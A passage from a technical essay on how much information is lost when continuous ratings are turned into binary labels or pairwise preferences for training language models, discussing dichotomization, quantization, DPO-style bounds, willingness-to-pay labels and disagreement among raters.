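Psychologists and medical researchers have for decades split continuous measurements into two categories, often to simplify an analysis. *The Cost of Dichotomization* (Cohen, 1983) calculates how this affects studies that look for a correlation. Splitting one of two normally distributed variables at its mean multiplies their correlation by 0.798 and their shared variance by 0.637, the square of 0.798. With a true correlation of 0.30 and 80 participants, a standard test detects the relationship 78% of the time before the split and 57% after it, the same rate as with 50 participants and the original measurements. Across the cases Cohen tried, splitting at the mean was equivalent to discarding about 38% of the sample, and splitting one standard deviation from the mean was equivalent to discarding about 55%.

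Cohen objected in particular to the marketing practice of separating only the "top box", the most favourable answer on a scale, from all the others. Jung and colleagues' thumbs-up rule for UltraFeedback split the ratings this way. A developer who does this with good ratings loses more information than one who splits them near the middle, unless about half the ratings are in the top category.

Some researchers defended the split because they considered their ratings too crude for finer distinctions. Cohen answered that splitting keeps the original measurement error and adds another by treating everyone on the same side as equal. The same argument applies to the information in noisy scores from language-model judges, but it depends on whoever uses the scores accounting for their noise, which a training objective may not do.

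The 64% figure also depends on the scores being roughly normally distributed. *Dichotomizing continuous predictors in multiple regression* (Royston, Altman and Sauerbrei, 2006) gives an efficiency of 65% for a normal variable split at its median but only 48% for an exponential one, which has many values near one end and a long tail. Ratings from language-model judges are often skewed the other way, with most responses near the top and a tail of poor ones. If that tail is exponential, a median split keeps 48% of the variance, but a threshold that separates only the lowest fifth keeps 65%. The median is therefore a poor default for such scores, because much of their information is about how bad the poor responses are.

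Using one threshold for all prompts discards more information when the prompts differ in difficulty. Suppose average scores vary across prompts as much as scores vary within a single prompt, both distributions are normal, and the developer sets the threshold at the overall average. Nearly all responses are then labeled "good" on an easy prompt and "bad" on a hard one. Averaging the formula over the prompts gives 48%, compared with 64% when each prompt has a threshold at its own median.

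Royston and colleagues warn against trying many thresholds and keeping the one with the best results. In medical studies, this raises the rate of false positives from a nominal 5% to between 25% and 50% and exaggerates the difference between the two groups. In data on 207 patients with a liver disease, the "optimal" age at which to divide them changed from 45 to 65 after adjustment for other factors. A developer who tunes a threshold on a benchmark similarly risks fitting chance patterns in that benchmark, and needs a separate test set to measure how much the threshold helped.

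### How much a few more categories restore

Cox (1957), in *Note on Grouping*, asked how to divide a variable into a few groups while keeping as much information as possible, and gave recommendations for a normal variable. Digitising a signal poses the same problem, and Max, in *Quantizing for Minimum Distortion*, derived equations for the levels that minimise the average squared error for a fixed number of levels. For a normal variable, minimising that error is the same as maximising the share of variance that the groups keep.

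With three categories, the best thresholds are 0.61 standard deviations either side of the mean. Each outer category then holds 27% of the responses, at an average distance of 1.22 standard deviations from the mean. The average of the middle category is the mean, so that category contributes nothing. The share kept is $2\times0.27\times1.22^2$, or about 81%. The table extends the calculation and adds the result for categories of equal size.

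| Categories | Best thresholds, in standard deviations from the mean | Share kept | Share kept with equal-sized categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 64% | 64% |
| 3 | ±0.61 | 81% | 79% |
| 4 | 0, ±0.98 | 88% | 86% |
| 5 | ±0.38, ±1.24 | 92% | 90% |
| 6 | 0, ±0.66, ±1.45 | 94% | 92% |

Most of the loss comes from using only two categories. Binarising removes 36 percentage points of the information, a third category restores 17 of them, and categories beyond the fifth add little. Altman and Royston (2006), in *The cost of dichotomising continuous variables*, similarly say that the loss can be quite small with four or five groups. Cabral Farias and Brossier (2013), in *Optimal Scalar Quantization for Parameter Estimation*, show that once there are many categories, the lost information falls exponentially with the number of bits. For a normal variable, four bits, or 16 categories, keep about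 99% of the information.

By this measure Quark's equal-sized groups are a sensible choice, since they keep only about two percentage points less than the best thresholds would. HelpSteer's annotators used a scale from 0 to 4, which could in principle keep 92% of a normally distributed quality. It would keep less if annotators gave nearly everything a 3 or a 4, because the scale would then be nearly binary. The figures also assume that the average score within each category is known, and grades like SteerLM's do not record it.

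The table is less encouraging for KTO and BCO, because their losses accept exactly two classes. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest giving extreme scores more weight, which gets around this limit. Using even two different weights on each side of the threshold turns two categories into four.

### What the winner of a comparison reveals

For pairs, the quantity to estimate is the true score gap, $\Delta$. Suppose a judge perceives this gap with some random error and names the response that seems better. If the error follows the standard logistic distribution, which resembles the normal but has somewhat heavier tails, the better response wins with probability $\sigma(\Delta)$, as in the Bradley–Terry model. The slope of $\sigma$ is $\sigma(1-\sigma)$, so the formula for a yes-or-no observation gives

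$$I_{\text{winner}}(\Delta)=\frac{\big[\sigma(\Delta)(1-\sigma(\Delta))\big]^2}{\sigma(\Delta)(1-\sigma(\Delta))}=\sigma(\Delta)\,\big(1-\sigma(\Delta)\big).$$

Suppose the judge instead reports the perceived gap, including the error. For a logistic variable, the squared derivative of the log density is $(1-2p)^2$, where $p$ is the fraction of the distribution below the observation. All values of $p$ from 0 to 1 are equally likely, so the information is $\int_0^1(1-2p)^2\,dp=1/3$, whatever the true gap. The last column of the table gives the number of judgements needed to estimate the gap with a standard error of 0.5, using the large-sample formula.

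| True gap $\Delta$ | Chance that the better response wins | Information in the winner | Share of the noisy gap's information | Judgements needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.25 | 75% | 16 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.105 | 31% | 38 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.018 | 5% | 226 |

With reported gaps, 12 judgements would be enough in every row. When two responses are nearly equal, naming the winner is therefore almost as informative as reporting the gap. When one response is much better, naming the winner gives almost no information about the size of the gap. A gap of 4 produces about 98 wins in 100 and a gap of 5 produces about 99, so distinguishing them takes hundreds of judgements. A single judgement still gets the order right 98% of the time at a gap of 4.

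This is a drawback of pairing the best response with the worst. Such pairs have the widest gaps and the most reliable order, but their labels carry the least information about how wide the gaps are. Tunstall and colleagues choose the rejected response at random, which produces narrower gaps on average. To the extent that errors in the ratings behave like errors in a comparison, the resulting labels carry more information about the size of the gaps, but more pairs are in the wrong order.

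The calculation requires each judgement to have its own independent error. Win rates indicate the size of a gap only because the worse response sometimes wins. A script that compares two stored scores picks the same winner every time, whether the gap is 0.01 or 0.75, so running it again gives no information about the size of the gap.

### From information to training examples

An estimate of one gap is still some way from a trained policy. Learning theory tries to close that distance with bounds on how much worse the trained policy can be than the best one, given $N$ training pairs. Viano, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information*, compare a known bound for DPO with new bounds for data that also record the difference between the two responses' ratings, which they call the rating gap. Let $J_\beta$ be the average true reward minus the KL penalty.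 With probability at least $1-\delta$, and up to a constant factor, the bound for DPO is

$$J_\beta(\pi^*)-J_\beta(\pi_{\text{DPO}})\;\lesssim\;\sqrt{\frac{C\,R_{\max}^2\,e^{4R_{\max}}\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{N}}.$$

Here $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward and $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies that training could choose from. The coefficient $C$ is large if some of those policies favour responses that the data rarely contain. Since the exponential is inside a square root, the bound on the error grows as $e^{2R_{\max}}$, and the number of pairs that guarantees a given error grows as $e^{4R_{\max}}$, apart from the factor $R_{\max}^2$.

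Viano and colleagues' ML-RDPO, one of their DPO variants that use rating gaps, has a bound of the same form in which $R_{\max}^2e^{4R_{\max}}$ gives way to

$$\min\big\{R_{\max}^2\,e^{R_{\max}},\;\;R_{\max}^2+V\big\},$$

apart from logarithmic factors, where $V$ is the variance of the errors in the rating gaps. If the ratings are accurate, the second term is the smaller one and the exponential disappears. If they are very noisy, the first term limits the damage.

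Only the first term remains when the ratings are useless and only the comparisons are left. It contains $e^{R_{\max}}$, not $e^{4R_{\max}}$, so part of the apparent improvement over DPO comes from a sharper proof rather than the extra data. The table compares the three expressions when $V$ is 1.

| $R_{\max}$ | DPO bound, $R_{\max}^2e^{4R_{\max}}$ | Comparisons only, sharper bound, $R_{\max}^2e^{R_{\max}}$ | With rating gaps, $R_{\max}^2+V$ |
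|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55 | 2.7 | 2 |
| 2 | 12,000 | 30 | 5 |
| 4 | 142 million | 870 | 17 |

These numbers omit constants, so they show growth, not counts of training pairs. In the fairer comparison, between the last two columns, rating gaps make little difference at $R_{\max}=1$ but a factor of about 50 at $R_{\max}=4$. The calculation for single gaps points to the same growth rate. The inverse of the information in a winner is exactly $2+e^{\Delta}+e^{-\Delta}$, which is close to $e^{\Delta}$ for a wide gap. Wide gaps therefore require more comparisons, and $R_{\max}$ is the widest gap that can occur.

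These guarantees assume that the recorded preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, that both responses in each pair are independent draws from the same policy, that the rewards are bounded, and that the set of available policies includes the optimal one for every such reward. ML-RDPO's bound also assumes that the errors in the rating gaps are normal with mean zero, and that they are independent of the errors in the preferences given the prompt and responses. The zero mean is the least plausible assumption. A judge that favours long answers will overstate the gap whenever the better response is longer, and more data of the same kind will not correct this.

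Viano and colleagues' other main algorithm, RDPO, needs no assumption about the distribution of the errors. Its bound replaces DPO's error term with the mean squared error of the rating gaps whenever that is smaller. But this guarantee requires the developer to set the weight on the ratings according to the ratio of the two errors, neither of which is known in practice. RDPO's bound also evaluates the policy under a weaker KL penalty than DPO's bound does, so the two guarantees concern slightly different objectives.

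All of these are upper bounds on how many pairs are needed, so DPO may need far fewer than its bound. Viano and colleagues report that the exponential dependence is only conjectured to be unavoidable in offline training. Online methods that generate new responses can confine it to less important terms.

### A claimed saving of K log K

Mohsin, Umer and Fox (2026), in *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization*, generate $K$ solutions to each problem, one per reasoning strategy, and have a language model score them from 0 to 1. They state that recovering the quality order of the solutions to $N$ problems takes on the order of $NK^2\log K$ binary comparisons but only $NK$ scores. The ratio is $K\log K$, which they put at about 24 for the $K=8$ they use.

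The proof starts from the $K!$ possible orders of $K$ solutions. A comparison gives at most one bit, so at least $\log_2 K!$ comparisons are necessary. For eight solutions that is 15.3 bits, or 16 comparisons. This bound grows only as $K\log K$. The additional factor of $K$ comes from assuming that pairs are drawn at random, with repeats, until every pair has appeared. Each new pair takes longer to find, on average, as fewer remain unseen.

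| Way of finding the order of 8 solutions | Observations |
|---|---|
| Score each solution | 8 |
| Choose each comparison in the light of earlier ones | 16 |
| Compare every pair once | 28 |
| Draw random pairs until all 28 have appeared | 110 on average |

Ranking eight solutions does not require comparing all 28 pairs, because if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C. Only the seven pairs of neighbours in the true order are necessary. It takes 73 random draws on average to find all seven. This number still grows as $K^2\log K$, so the claimed growth rate is right for random pairs, even though the proof unnecessarily requires every pair to be drawn. With well-chosen pairs, the advantage of scores falls from a factor of about $K\log K$ to about $\log K$, and for eight solutions it is exactly two.

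Mohsin and colleagues concede in an appendix that a sorting procedure needs only about $K\log K$ comparisons. They defend random sampling as the realistic case, since annotators usually work through pairs in batches and cannot wait for earlier results. This is reasonable for human comparisons but does not apply to a developer who already has the scores, because a script can compare any pair on demand. Their own training pairs were not random either. For choosing a strategy, they paired the best solution to each problem with each of the other seven.

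The theorem also counts a score and a comparison as one observation each, and assumes both are free of error. An exact score can contain any number of bits, so part of the advantage of scores comes from counting observations instead of bits. The saving is in the number of observations needed to learn the order of the solutions, which preference labels already preserve. It doesn't measure the value of the magnitudes that labels discard.

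Their experiment on the amount of data showed a much smaller benefit. They trained ordinary DPO and their method on 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of one set of pairs and measured how often each model won on held-out comparisons. With an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model, ordinary DPO won 46.8% of comparisons on a quarter of the data, against 45.6% for their method. Their method led from half the data onwards and finished at 58.9% against 56.4%. On three quarters of the data it reached 56.1%, almost what ordinary DPO achieved with all of it. The other two models tested followed the same pattern, so the method needed about a quarter fewer pairs than ordinary DPO for similar results.

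## Can more labels recover the missing magnitudes?

Repeated comparisons can reveal the size of a score gap, because raters make mistakes and make more of them when two responses are close. Under the Bradley–Terry model the relation is exact. If one response wins a share $p$ of its comparisons with another, solving $p=\sigma(\Delta)$ for the gap gives

$$\Delta=\log\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

If one response beats another 73% of the time, its odds of winning are 0.73/0.27, or about 2.7 to 1. The gap between their scores is the natural logarithm of those odds, about 1, so the win rate gives the size of the gap even though no rater stated it. By the Fisher information formula, 100 comparisons estimate this gap with a standard error of 0.23, and about 500 reduce the error to 0.1. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) note in *Distortion of AI Alignment* that with enough comparisons from a single rater who follows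 the model, the fitted scores approach the true ones up to an added constant, which doesn't affect the optimal policy.

### From win rates to gaps

In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Parker Whitfill and Stewy Slocum object that real preference datasets usually compare each pair only once, which gives a win rate of either 0% or 100%. A reward model partly overcomes this problem by pooling similar pairs, so that many single outcomes act like one win rate. Gaps also add up along a chain. If response F beats E 73% of the time and G beats F 73% of the time, the model gives G and E a gap of 2, even if nobody compared them.

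Pooling gives the right gaps only if the real win rates follow the Bradley–Terry model. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove that fitting the model finds the scores whose predicted win rates are closest to the real ones, measured by KL divergence. If the real rates don't follow the model, more data only brings the scores closer to this best fit. In a simulation with 131,072 comparisons, the predicted win rates were off by an average of 2.8 percentage points when the data followed the model and 6.6 points when the data didn't.

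A model can fit the labels perfectly and still score responses on something other than quality. Pukdee and colleagues show that the model fits exactly whenever the chosen and rejected responses come independently from two separate sources. The score of a response is then the log of how many times more likely the chosen source is to produce it than the rejected source. If a developer marks every answer from a strong model as chosen and every answer from a weak one as rejected, a phrase typical of the strong model would raise an answer's score whether or not it improved the answer.

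Labels computed from stored scores always favor the higher-scoring response, so labeling the same pair again reveals nothing about the size of the gap. A script could imitate a fallible rater by picking the higher-scoring response with probability $\sigma(\Delta)$, where $\Delta$ is the score gap. Repeated labels would then reflect the size of the gap, but the developer must already know the gap to compute that probability.

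Human errors show how easily people can tell two responses apart, which may have little to do with how much the difference matters. Whitfill and Slocum compare an answer whose only flaw is an obvious spelling mistake with one that gives dangerous medical advice. Each would lose nearly every comparison with a better version. If both lose 98% of the time, the formula assigns them the same gap, about 4.

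A developer would also have to know in advance how error rates depend on gaps, as Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025) emphasise in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*. They consider raters who choose a response of utility $u_1$ over one of utility $u_2$ with probability $u_1/(u_1+u_2)$, where utility is the value of a response to the person judging it. Utilities of 1 and 0.5 then produce the same 67% win rate as utilities of 0.2 and 0.1, although the gaps are 0.5 and 0.1. More comparisons between responses to the same prompt would not distinguish these cases.

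Some practical evidence suggests that repeated labels help. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim et al., 2025) trained reward models to give larger reward gaps to comparisons that showed signs of a stronger preference. The training data came from MultiPref, which has four annotations per pair. Using agreement among annotators as the sign of strength raised accuracy on the RewardBench 2 benchmark by 3.0 percentage points over an ordinary Bradley–Terry model, and matching that model took about 30% fewer pairs. Using the annotators' own ratings of a preference as "slight" or "clear" instead raised accuracy by only 0.6 points, which was not statistically significant.

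Response time did poorly in the same experiment. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) recommends it because it costs almost nothing to collect and people tend to decide faster when they strongly prefer one option. MultiPref's annotators also had to answer other questions about each pair, which may have obscured this effect. Agreement between annotators costs more to measure, and using 30% fewer pairs is unlikely to save a developer enough to cover three extra labels on each. Agreement also mixes how strongly each person prefers a response with how many people prefer it.

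### Trade-offs between prompts

Whitfill and Slocum prove that no algorithm that learns only from comparisons between responses to the same prompt can always select the best available model, however many comparisons it has. A case with two prompts is enough to prove this. Suppose training can produce only two models, one that gives the better answer to a medical question and one that writes the better poem. One developer values the medical improvement at 5 and the poetic one at 1, and so prefers the first model. Another developer reverses these values and prefers the second. Both developers agree about which response to each prompt is better, so their comparisons are identical. The algorithm therefore chooses the same model for both, which is the wrong model for one of them.

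This argument holds even if all raters agree, since each dataset expresses one developer's preferences, and it doesn't assume the Bradley–Terry model or any limit on computing power. But it does assume that the labels are free of noise. If raters made Bradley–Terry errors with the same amount of noise on both prompts, the medical improvement would win 99% of the time for the first developer and 73% for the second, and an algorithm could tell the two developers apart. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out recovering magnitudes from repeated noisy comparisons, and Whitfill and Slocum's objection to that approach depends on their spelling example.

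The theorem also requires a limited choice of models. A model that could answer each prompt independently would give the better medical answer and write the better poem, and comparisons are enough to find both. In practice the model's capacity is finite and training keeps it close to the reference policy, so one improvement may prevent another. Whitfill and Slocum offer evidence that this happens. They tracked 100 validation examples during a DPO run, and 27% ended with a higher loss than at the start, even though the average loss fell. Some of these increases may be ordinary failures to generalise, so the figure doesn't measure how often one improvement prevents another.

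The developer could solve the two-model problem with a different comparison, by saying which model is better overall, which is also an ordinal judgement. Kaufmann and colleagues point out that, under reasonable assumptions, ranking comparisons by strength determines all the scores up to an additive constant and a change of scale. People can therefore supply the missing information without stating numbers, if asked which of two improvements matters more.

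Zhao and colleagues had already studied how large the loss can be. They describe a pretrained model as a collection of strategies, and further training as learning which strategy to use for which query. Because the model cannot tell all queries apart, it must sometimes use the same strategy for several of them. The table adds numbers to their example.

| Strategy | Utility on query 1 | Query 2 | Query 3 | Average utility | Comparisons won, out of 6 |
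|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.67 | 4 |
| Specialist 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.33 | 2 |
| All-rounder | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.77 | 3 |

Counting wins favours specialist 1, although the all-rounder has the highest average. If the all-rounder's utilities were 0.6, 0.6 and 0.1, every comparison would have the same result, but specialist 1 would be the best choice. Zhao and colleagues prove that for any pretrained model and any training method, there is some objective on which noise-free comparisons lead to a bad choice. On that objective, the best achievable average utility exceeds the trained model's by a factor that grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of strategies. Unlimited data doesn't help, even if the method chooses its own comparisons.

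They suggest that backtracking, in which a reasoning model stops to check and revise its work, is an all-rounder of this kind. It makes answers to easy questions longer but corrects mistakes on hard ones. For each of 50 questions, they generated one correct answer with backtracking and one without, then asked Gemini 2.0 Pro to choose between them. It preferred the answer without backtracking in a substantial majority of cases. This shows which correct answers a judge prefers, but not how a model trained on those judgements would behave. The theoretical result for combining the two kinds of feedback is more encouraging. In the single-choice version of the problem, scoring a few strategies is enough to keep the loss within a constant factor, and the number that need scores grows only as the square of the logarithm of the total number of strategies.

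### Asking people for amounts of money

Whitfill and Slocum collected magnitudes directly by asking labellers for the most they would be happy to pay to replace the worse response with the better one. Some labellers instead valued each improvement relative to a reference improvement worth 1, and the dataset includes both kinds of judgement. It has more than 25,000 judgements of responses from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots, and from Anthropic's preference data. Labellers reported informally that giving an amount took 6 to 10% longer than only choosing the better response. In a pair with a high value of 6.34, the worse answer to a question about data structures was just the spreadsheet error "#NAME?". In a pair valued at 0.13, both answers explained "nuclear family" adequately.

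Labellers stated what they would pay but did not actually pay it. Whitfill and Slocum cite earlier experiments in which stated and paid amounts did not differ greatly, and they divide each labeller's amounts by that labeller's standard deviation, so uniform exaggeration would do no harm. But if people overstate what they would pay for safer medical advice and not for a better poem, the data will misrepresent the trade-off it is meant to settle. The judgements are also noisy, with labellers agreeing about 67% of the time in a separate check, and each training pair has an amount from only one person.

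Their training objective, Cardinal Direct Preference Optimization or CDPO, fits the policy to the amounts by least squares:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CDPO}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(\beta\log\tfrac{\pi_\theta(y'|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y'|x)}-\beta\log\tfrac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}-w\Big)^2\Big].$$

Here $w$ is the amount a labeller would pay to get $y'$ instead of $y$. The loss is zero when the difference in implicit rewards equals $w$, which is the condition the optimal policy satisfies if $w$ is the true score gap. REBEL, an earlier method, has the same form but takes its gaps from a reward model. With the running example's score gaps as $w$, the loss starts at 0.06 for "D over C" and 0.56 for "D over A", and the initial push on the second pair is three times as strong. DPO starts with equal pushes on both.

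In the first of three experiments, Whitfill and Slocum used DPO and CDPO only to set the proportions in which to mix two models, which avoided full training. The models differed on only three prompts, and labellers gave choices, amounts and an overall preference between the models. Over 401 trials, CDPO put more weight on the preferred model 90.3% of the time and DPO 83.3%. The two methods disagreed in 48 trials. The reported percentages imply that CDPO was right in 32 of these, DPO was right in 4, and both counted as correct in 12 because the labeller was indifferent. This is good evidence that the amounts contain usable information about trade-offs, though Whitfill and Slocum piloted several designs and expanded the one with promising results.

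The simulated-reward run is closest to the situation of a developer who already has scores. A reward model scored pairs of UltraFeedback responses. CDPO trained on the score gaps, while DPO trained only on which response scored higher. Both started from the same 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, and CDPO's gain over that model's average score was 50% larger than DPO's. CDPO scored higher after 2,000 steps than DPO did at the end of its run, after more than 14,000. The two did about equally well on pairs with small score gaps, and CDPO's lead was largest on pairs with wide gaps.

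Whitfill and Slocum infer that CDPO would still perform better with a tenth of the data, although these step counts support only about a seventh. They fine-tuned the reward model on their own willingness-to-pay data, then used it both to supply the gaps and to score the results. The run therefore shows that magnitudes help a policy raise the score it trains on, but not whether people would prefer its responses.

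The third experiment used the human amounts for training. The first five rows of the table show how often the trained model's implicit reward was higher for the preferred response.

| Measure | DPO | CDPO |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs, equal weight | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Weighted by willingness to pay | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Weighted by importance, according to Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Pairs that differ mainly in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
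| Pairs that differ mainly in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Arena-Hard win rate against GPT-4 | 3.8% | 5.9% |

The pattern fits the theory, since CDPO gives up accuracy on style and gains some on substance. But 51% accuracy in choosing between two responses is barely better than guessing. On Arena-Hard, CDPO won 55% more often than DPO, but both models lost at least 94% of the time. Whitfill and Slocum report no error bars for this experiment. In some cases, the choice of β mattered more than the method. At β = 0.01, the equal-weight accuracies were 50% for DPO and 65% for CDPO, while at β = 0.25 both fell to 34%, well below chance. The two methods scored nearly the same on the knowledge tests MMLU, AGIEval and TruthfulQA.

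### When raters disagree

Win rates are even harder to interpret when the labels come from people who want different things. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) gives an example in which three equally common types of user each score summaries by length.

| User type | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers long | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Prefers short | 4 | 1 | 0 |
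| Slightly prefers medium | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

Even if every user makes Bradley–Terry errors, the medium summary beats the long one in 50.3% of comparisons, because two of the three types prefer it. Applying the single-rater formula to this win rate gives a gap of 0.01 in favour of medium, but the true average gap is 0.33 in favour of long. A population in which everyone prefers medium by 0.01 would produce the same win rate, so collecting more labels would make the 50.3% estimate more precise without showing which population produced it. Shirali and colleagues prove more generally that, with two or more types of user, anonymous comparisons cannot determine which response has the highest average score.

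They also show that, with enough data, DPO's implicit rewards instead rank responses by their average chance of beating the other responses in the dataset, a voting rule called the Borda count. The ranking therefore depends on which responses the developer included and how often. Shirali and colleagues estimated scores for the answer options in 1,519 Pew survey questions and found that changing how often each option appeared could alter the ranking in 306 of them.

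Gölz and colleagues calculate how much average utility this ambiguity can cost. Suppose utilities lie between 0 and 1 and a user prefers one response to another with probability $\sigma(\kappa(u_1-u_2))$, where a larger κ means that choices follow utilities more reliably. If each user makes one comparison, then even with unlimited users no method can guarantee a larger share of the best possible average utility than

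$$\frac{2}{\kappa}\cdot\frac{1-e^{-\kappa}}{1+e^{-\kappa}}.$$

This limit on the guarantee is 92% at κ = 1, 39% at κ = 5 and 20% at κ = 10. It falls as raters become more reliable, because only their errors show how strongly they feel. Nash learning, an alternative to DPO, reaches the limit by looking for a policy that no other permitted policy beats on average. DPO can do much worse, and its worst-case loss may grow exponentially in κ when the policy must stay close to the reference. Collecting several comparisons from each user would not improve the limit for either method.

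Gölz and colleagues assume a policy that can respond to each prompt independently, so their loss comes entirely from disagreement among raters. Whitfill and Slocum's theorem concerns a single set of preferences and a limited model. A developer with many raters and a finite model may therefore face both problems.

The most useful extra labels show who disagrees with whom. In *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) consider a pair of responses on which anonymous raters split evenly. The raters may all be choosing at random, half may firmly prefer each response, or all may consider the two equal and guess because the form requires an answer. Asking the same raters again identifies a firm split, because raters with firm preferences repeat their choices, while those who are guessing contradict themselves half the time. Letting raters abstain identifies ties. Neither change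 alone separates all three cases. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) similarly describes research that recommends ternary or other richer feedback when groups differ in ways the developer cannot observe.

If the developer can get a label from every type of user, they can recover the average gap. Shirali and colleagues do this by using only the comparisons on which all types agree. In the summary example, all three types choose the long version 6.9% of the time and the medium version 2.5% of the time. The ratio is 2.7. Its logarithm is 1, and dividing by the three types gives the correct average gap of 0.33. This method discards 91% of the comparisons. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types, any loss that trains the policy directly must discard every disagreement to reliably find the optimum.

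In a test of the approach on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, with simulated users who cared only about length, the share of test pairs that the policy ranked correctly by average score rose from 67.4% to 71.7%. Building the training data meant resampling each pair's labels until all three user types agreed, which would be expensive with real annotators. If the developer knows each annotator's type, a less wasteful method is to train a separate reward model for each type and average their scores.

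Knowing which groups users belong to also helps when each person makes only one comparison. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) extend Gölz and colleagues' guarantee to every group in a list at once, even if the groups overlap, by letting the policy respond differently to different groups (*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*). If nearly all members of a group share a favourite response and the policy is allowed to give it every time, the loss for that group almost disappears. They tested this on people's ratings of four coffees, training on one simulated comparison per person. For the worst-off group, the best single choice was on average 1.28 times as good as what Nash learning provided, compared with 1.08 times for their method.

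## What does a model learn differently from labels?

The formula for the optimal policy accepts any number in place of the score, so counting "good" as 1 and "bad" as 0 gives the exact optimal policy for each threshold. The table gives the results for the four-response example, with β = 0.2 and a reference probability of 0.25 for each response, as before. The last three columns use the original scores, and the net value is the average score minus 0.2 times the KL divergence.

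| Training signal | A (0.2) | B (0.6) | C (0.7) | D (0.95) | Average score | KL | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw scores | 0.016 | 0.117 | 0.193 | 0.674 | 0.849 | 0.49 | 0.752 |
| Threshold at 0.5 | 0.002 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.749 | 0.27 | 0.694 |
| Threshold at 0.65 | 0.003 | 0.003 | 0.497 | 0.497 | 0.822 | 0.65 | 0.692 |
| Threshold at 0.9 | 0.007 | 0.007 | 0.007 | 0.980 | 0.941 | 1.27 | 0.688 |

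With a threshold of 0.65, the policy moves further from the reference than the raw-score policy does but gets a lower average score. Training on raw scores with a slightly larger β would reach the same average of 0.822 at a KL of only 0.37. The extra movement raises C's probability from 25% to 50%, when it should fall to 19%.

Part of the problem is scale, since the labels "good" and "bad" are 1 apart while the average scores of the two classes are only 0.425 apart. A developer can correct for this with a larger β. Raising β to about 0.35 lowers the KL to 0.49, the same as for raw scores, but also lowers the average score to 0.80. Choosing β separately for each threshold to maximise the net value gives 0.70, 0.71 and 0.73 for thresholds of 0.5, 0.65 and 0.9. All three are below 0.752, and the highest is for the threshold that kept the least variance, 0.9, while the lowest is for the one that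 kept the most, 0.5.

A smaller β cannot remove the difference either. Two responses with the same label have the same exponential factor, so the ratio of their probabilities stays what it was under the reference policy. Training on labels can move probability from the lower class to the upper one, but not from C to D. Even if all the probability moves to the upper class, the average score only reaches the reference policy's average within that class. This limit is (0.7 + 0.95)/2 = 0.825 for a threshold of 0.65, and 0.75 for a threshold of 0.5. Training on raw scores can bring the average as close to 0.95 as desired.

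The ceiling is exact only for a policy that can set each response's probability independently. In a neural network, the same parameters affect the probabilities of all responses, so learning that C and D are better than A and B might also lead the model to favour D over C. How much this helps has to be tested by experiment.

### A test with boxes instead of text

The cleanest test comes from computer vision. In *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, Ramasubramanian, Arora and colleagues (2026) trained a network to draw a box around the main object in a photograph. The reward was the area shared by the network's box and the correct one, divided by the total area the two boxes cover, so it ranged from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match. During training, the network sampled up to 1,024 boxes per image, and each update made the better boxes more likely.

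One version trained on the overlap itself. Two others trained on a label that was 1 if the overlap exceeded a threshold (0.5 for one, 0.75 for the other) and 0 otherwise. The training objective, TailRL, reduces exactly to an earlier method, MaxRL, when every reward is 0 or 1, so the versions differed only in the reward. The table gives the approximate share of test images on which the network's box passed each of three standards.

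| Reward used in training | Overlap above 0.5 | Above 0.75 | Above 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full overlap | 0.78 | 0.63 | 0.39 |
| Label with threshold 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.63 | 0.24 |
| Label with threshold 0.5 | 0.78 | 0.30 | 0.02 |

Networks trained on a thresholded label did as well as the one trained on the full overlap when tested at or below the label's threshold. They did worse at stricter thresholds, and the gap widened as the test threshold rose. Of the boxes that passed 0.5, half also passed 0.9 when the network had trained on the full overlap, but only about 3% did when it had trained on the 0.5 label. Sharing parameters evidently did little to help the network progress from acceptable boxes to precise ones. As more boxes were sampled per image, the networks trained on labels levelled off at the stricter thresholds, while the one trained on the full overlap kept improving.

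The middle row is the encouraging one for a developer who must use a threshold. Training on the stricter label did not reduce performance at the looser standard, so a threshold near the quality the developer wants is safer than a lenient one, provided the model reaches that threshold often enough to learn from it.

The comparison is favourable to continuous rewards because a program computes the overlap exactly, so all the detail above the threshold is real. By contrast, some of the detail in a reward model's score for an essay is noise. The full score is also not enough if the objective uses it poorly. GRPO and RLOO, a similar online method, used the same full overlap and 1,024 boxes per image but still did worse than TailRL with 16, even at the 0.5 standard.

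### Pairs with no stopping point

Preference pairs avoid the ceiling, because "D over C" preserves an order that a threshold would erase. But they have a different defect, which can be seen in the DPO loss, $-\log\sigma(u)$, where $u$ is the difference between the implicit rewards of D and C. The correct value of $u$ is the score gap, 0.25. The table shows how strongly the loss pushes $u$ up at that value and beyond it, measured by the slope of the loss.

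| Implicit reward gap $u$ | How many times likelier D is than C (β = 0.2) | Loss | Push towards a wider gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 0.25 | 3.5 | 0.58 | 0.44 |
| 1 | 148 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 3.3 million | 0.05 | 0.05 |

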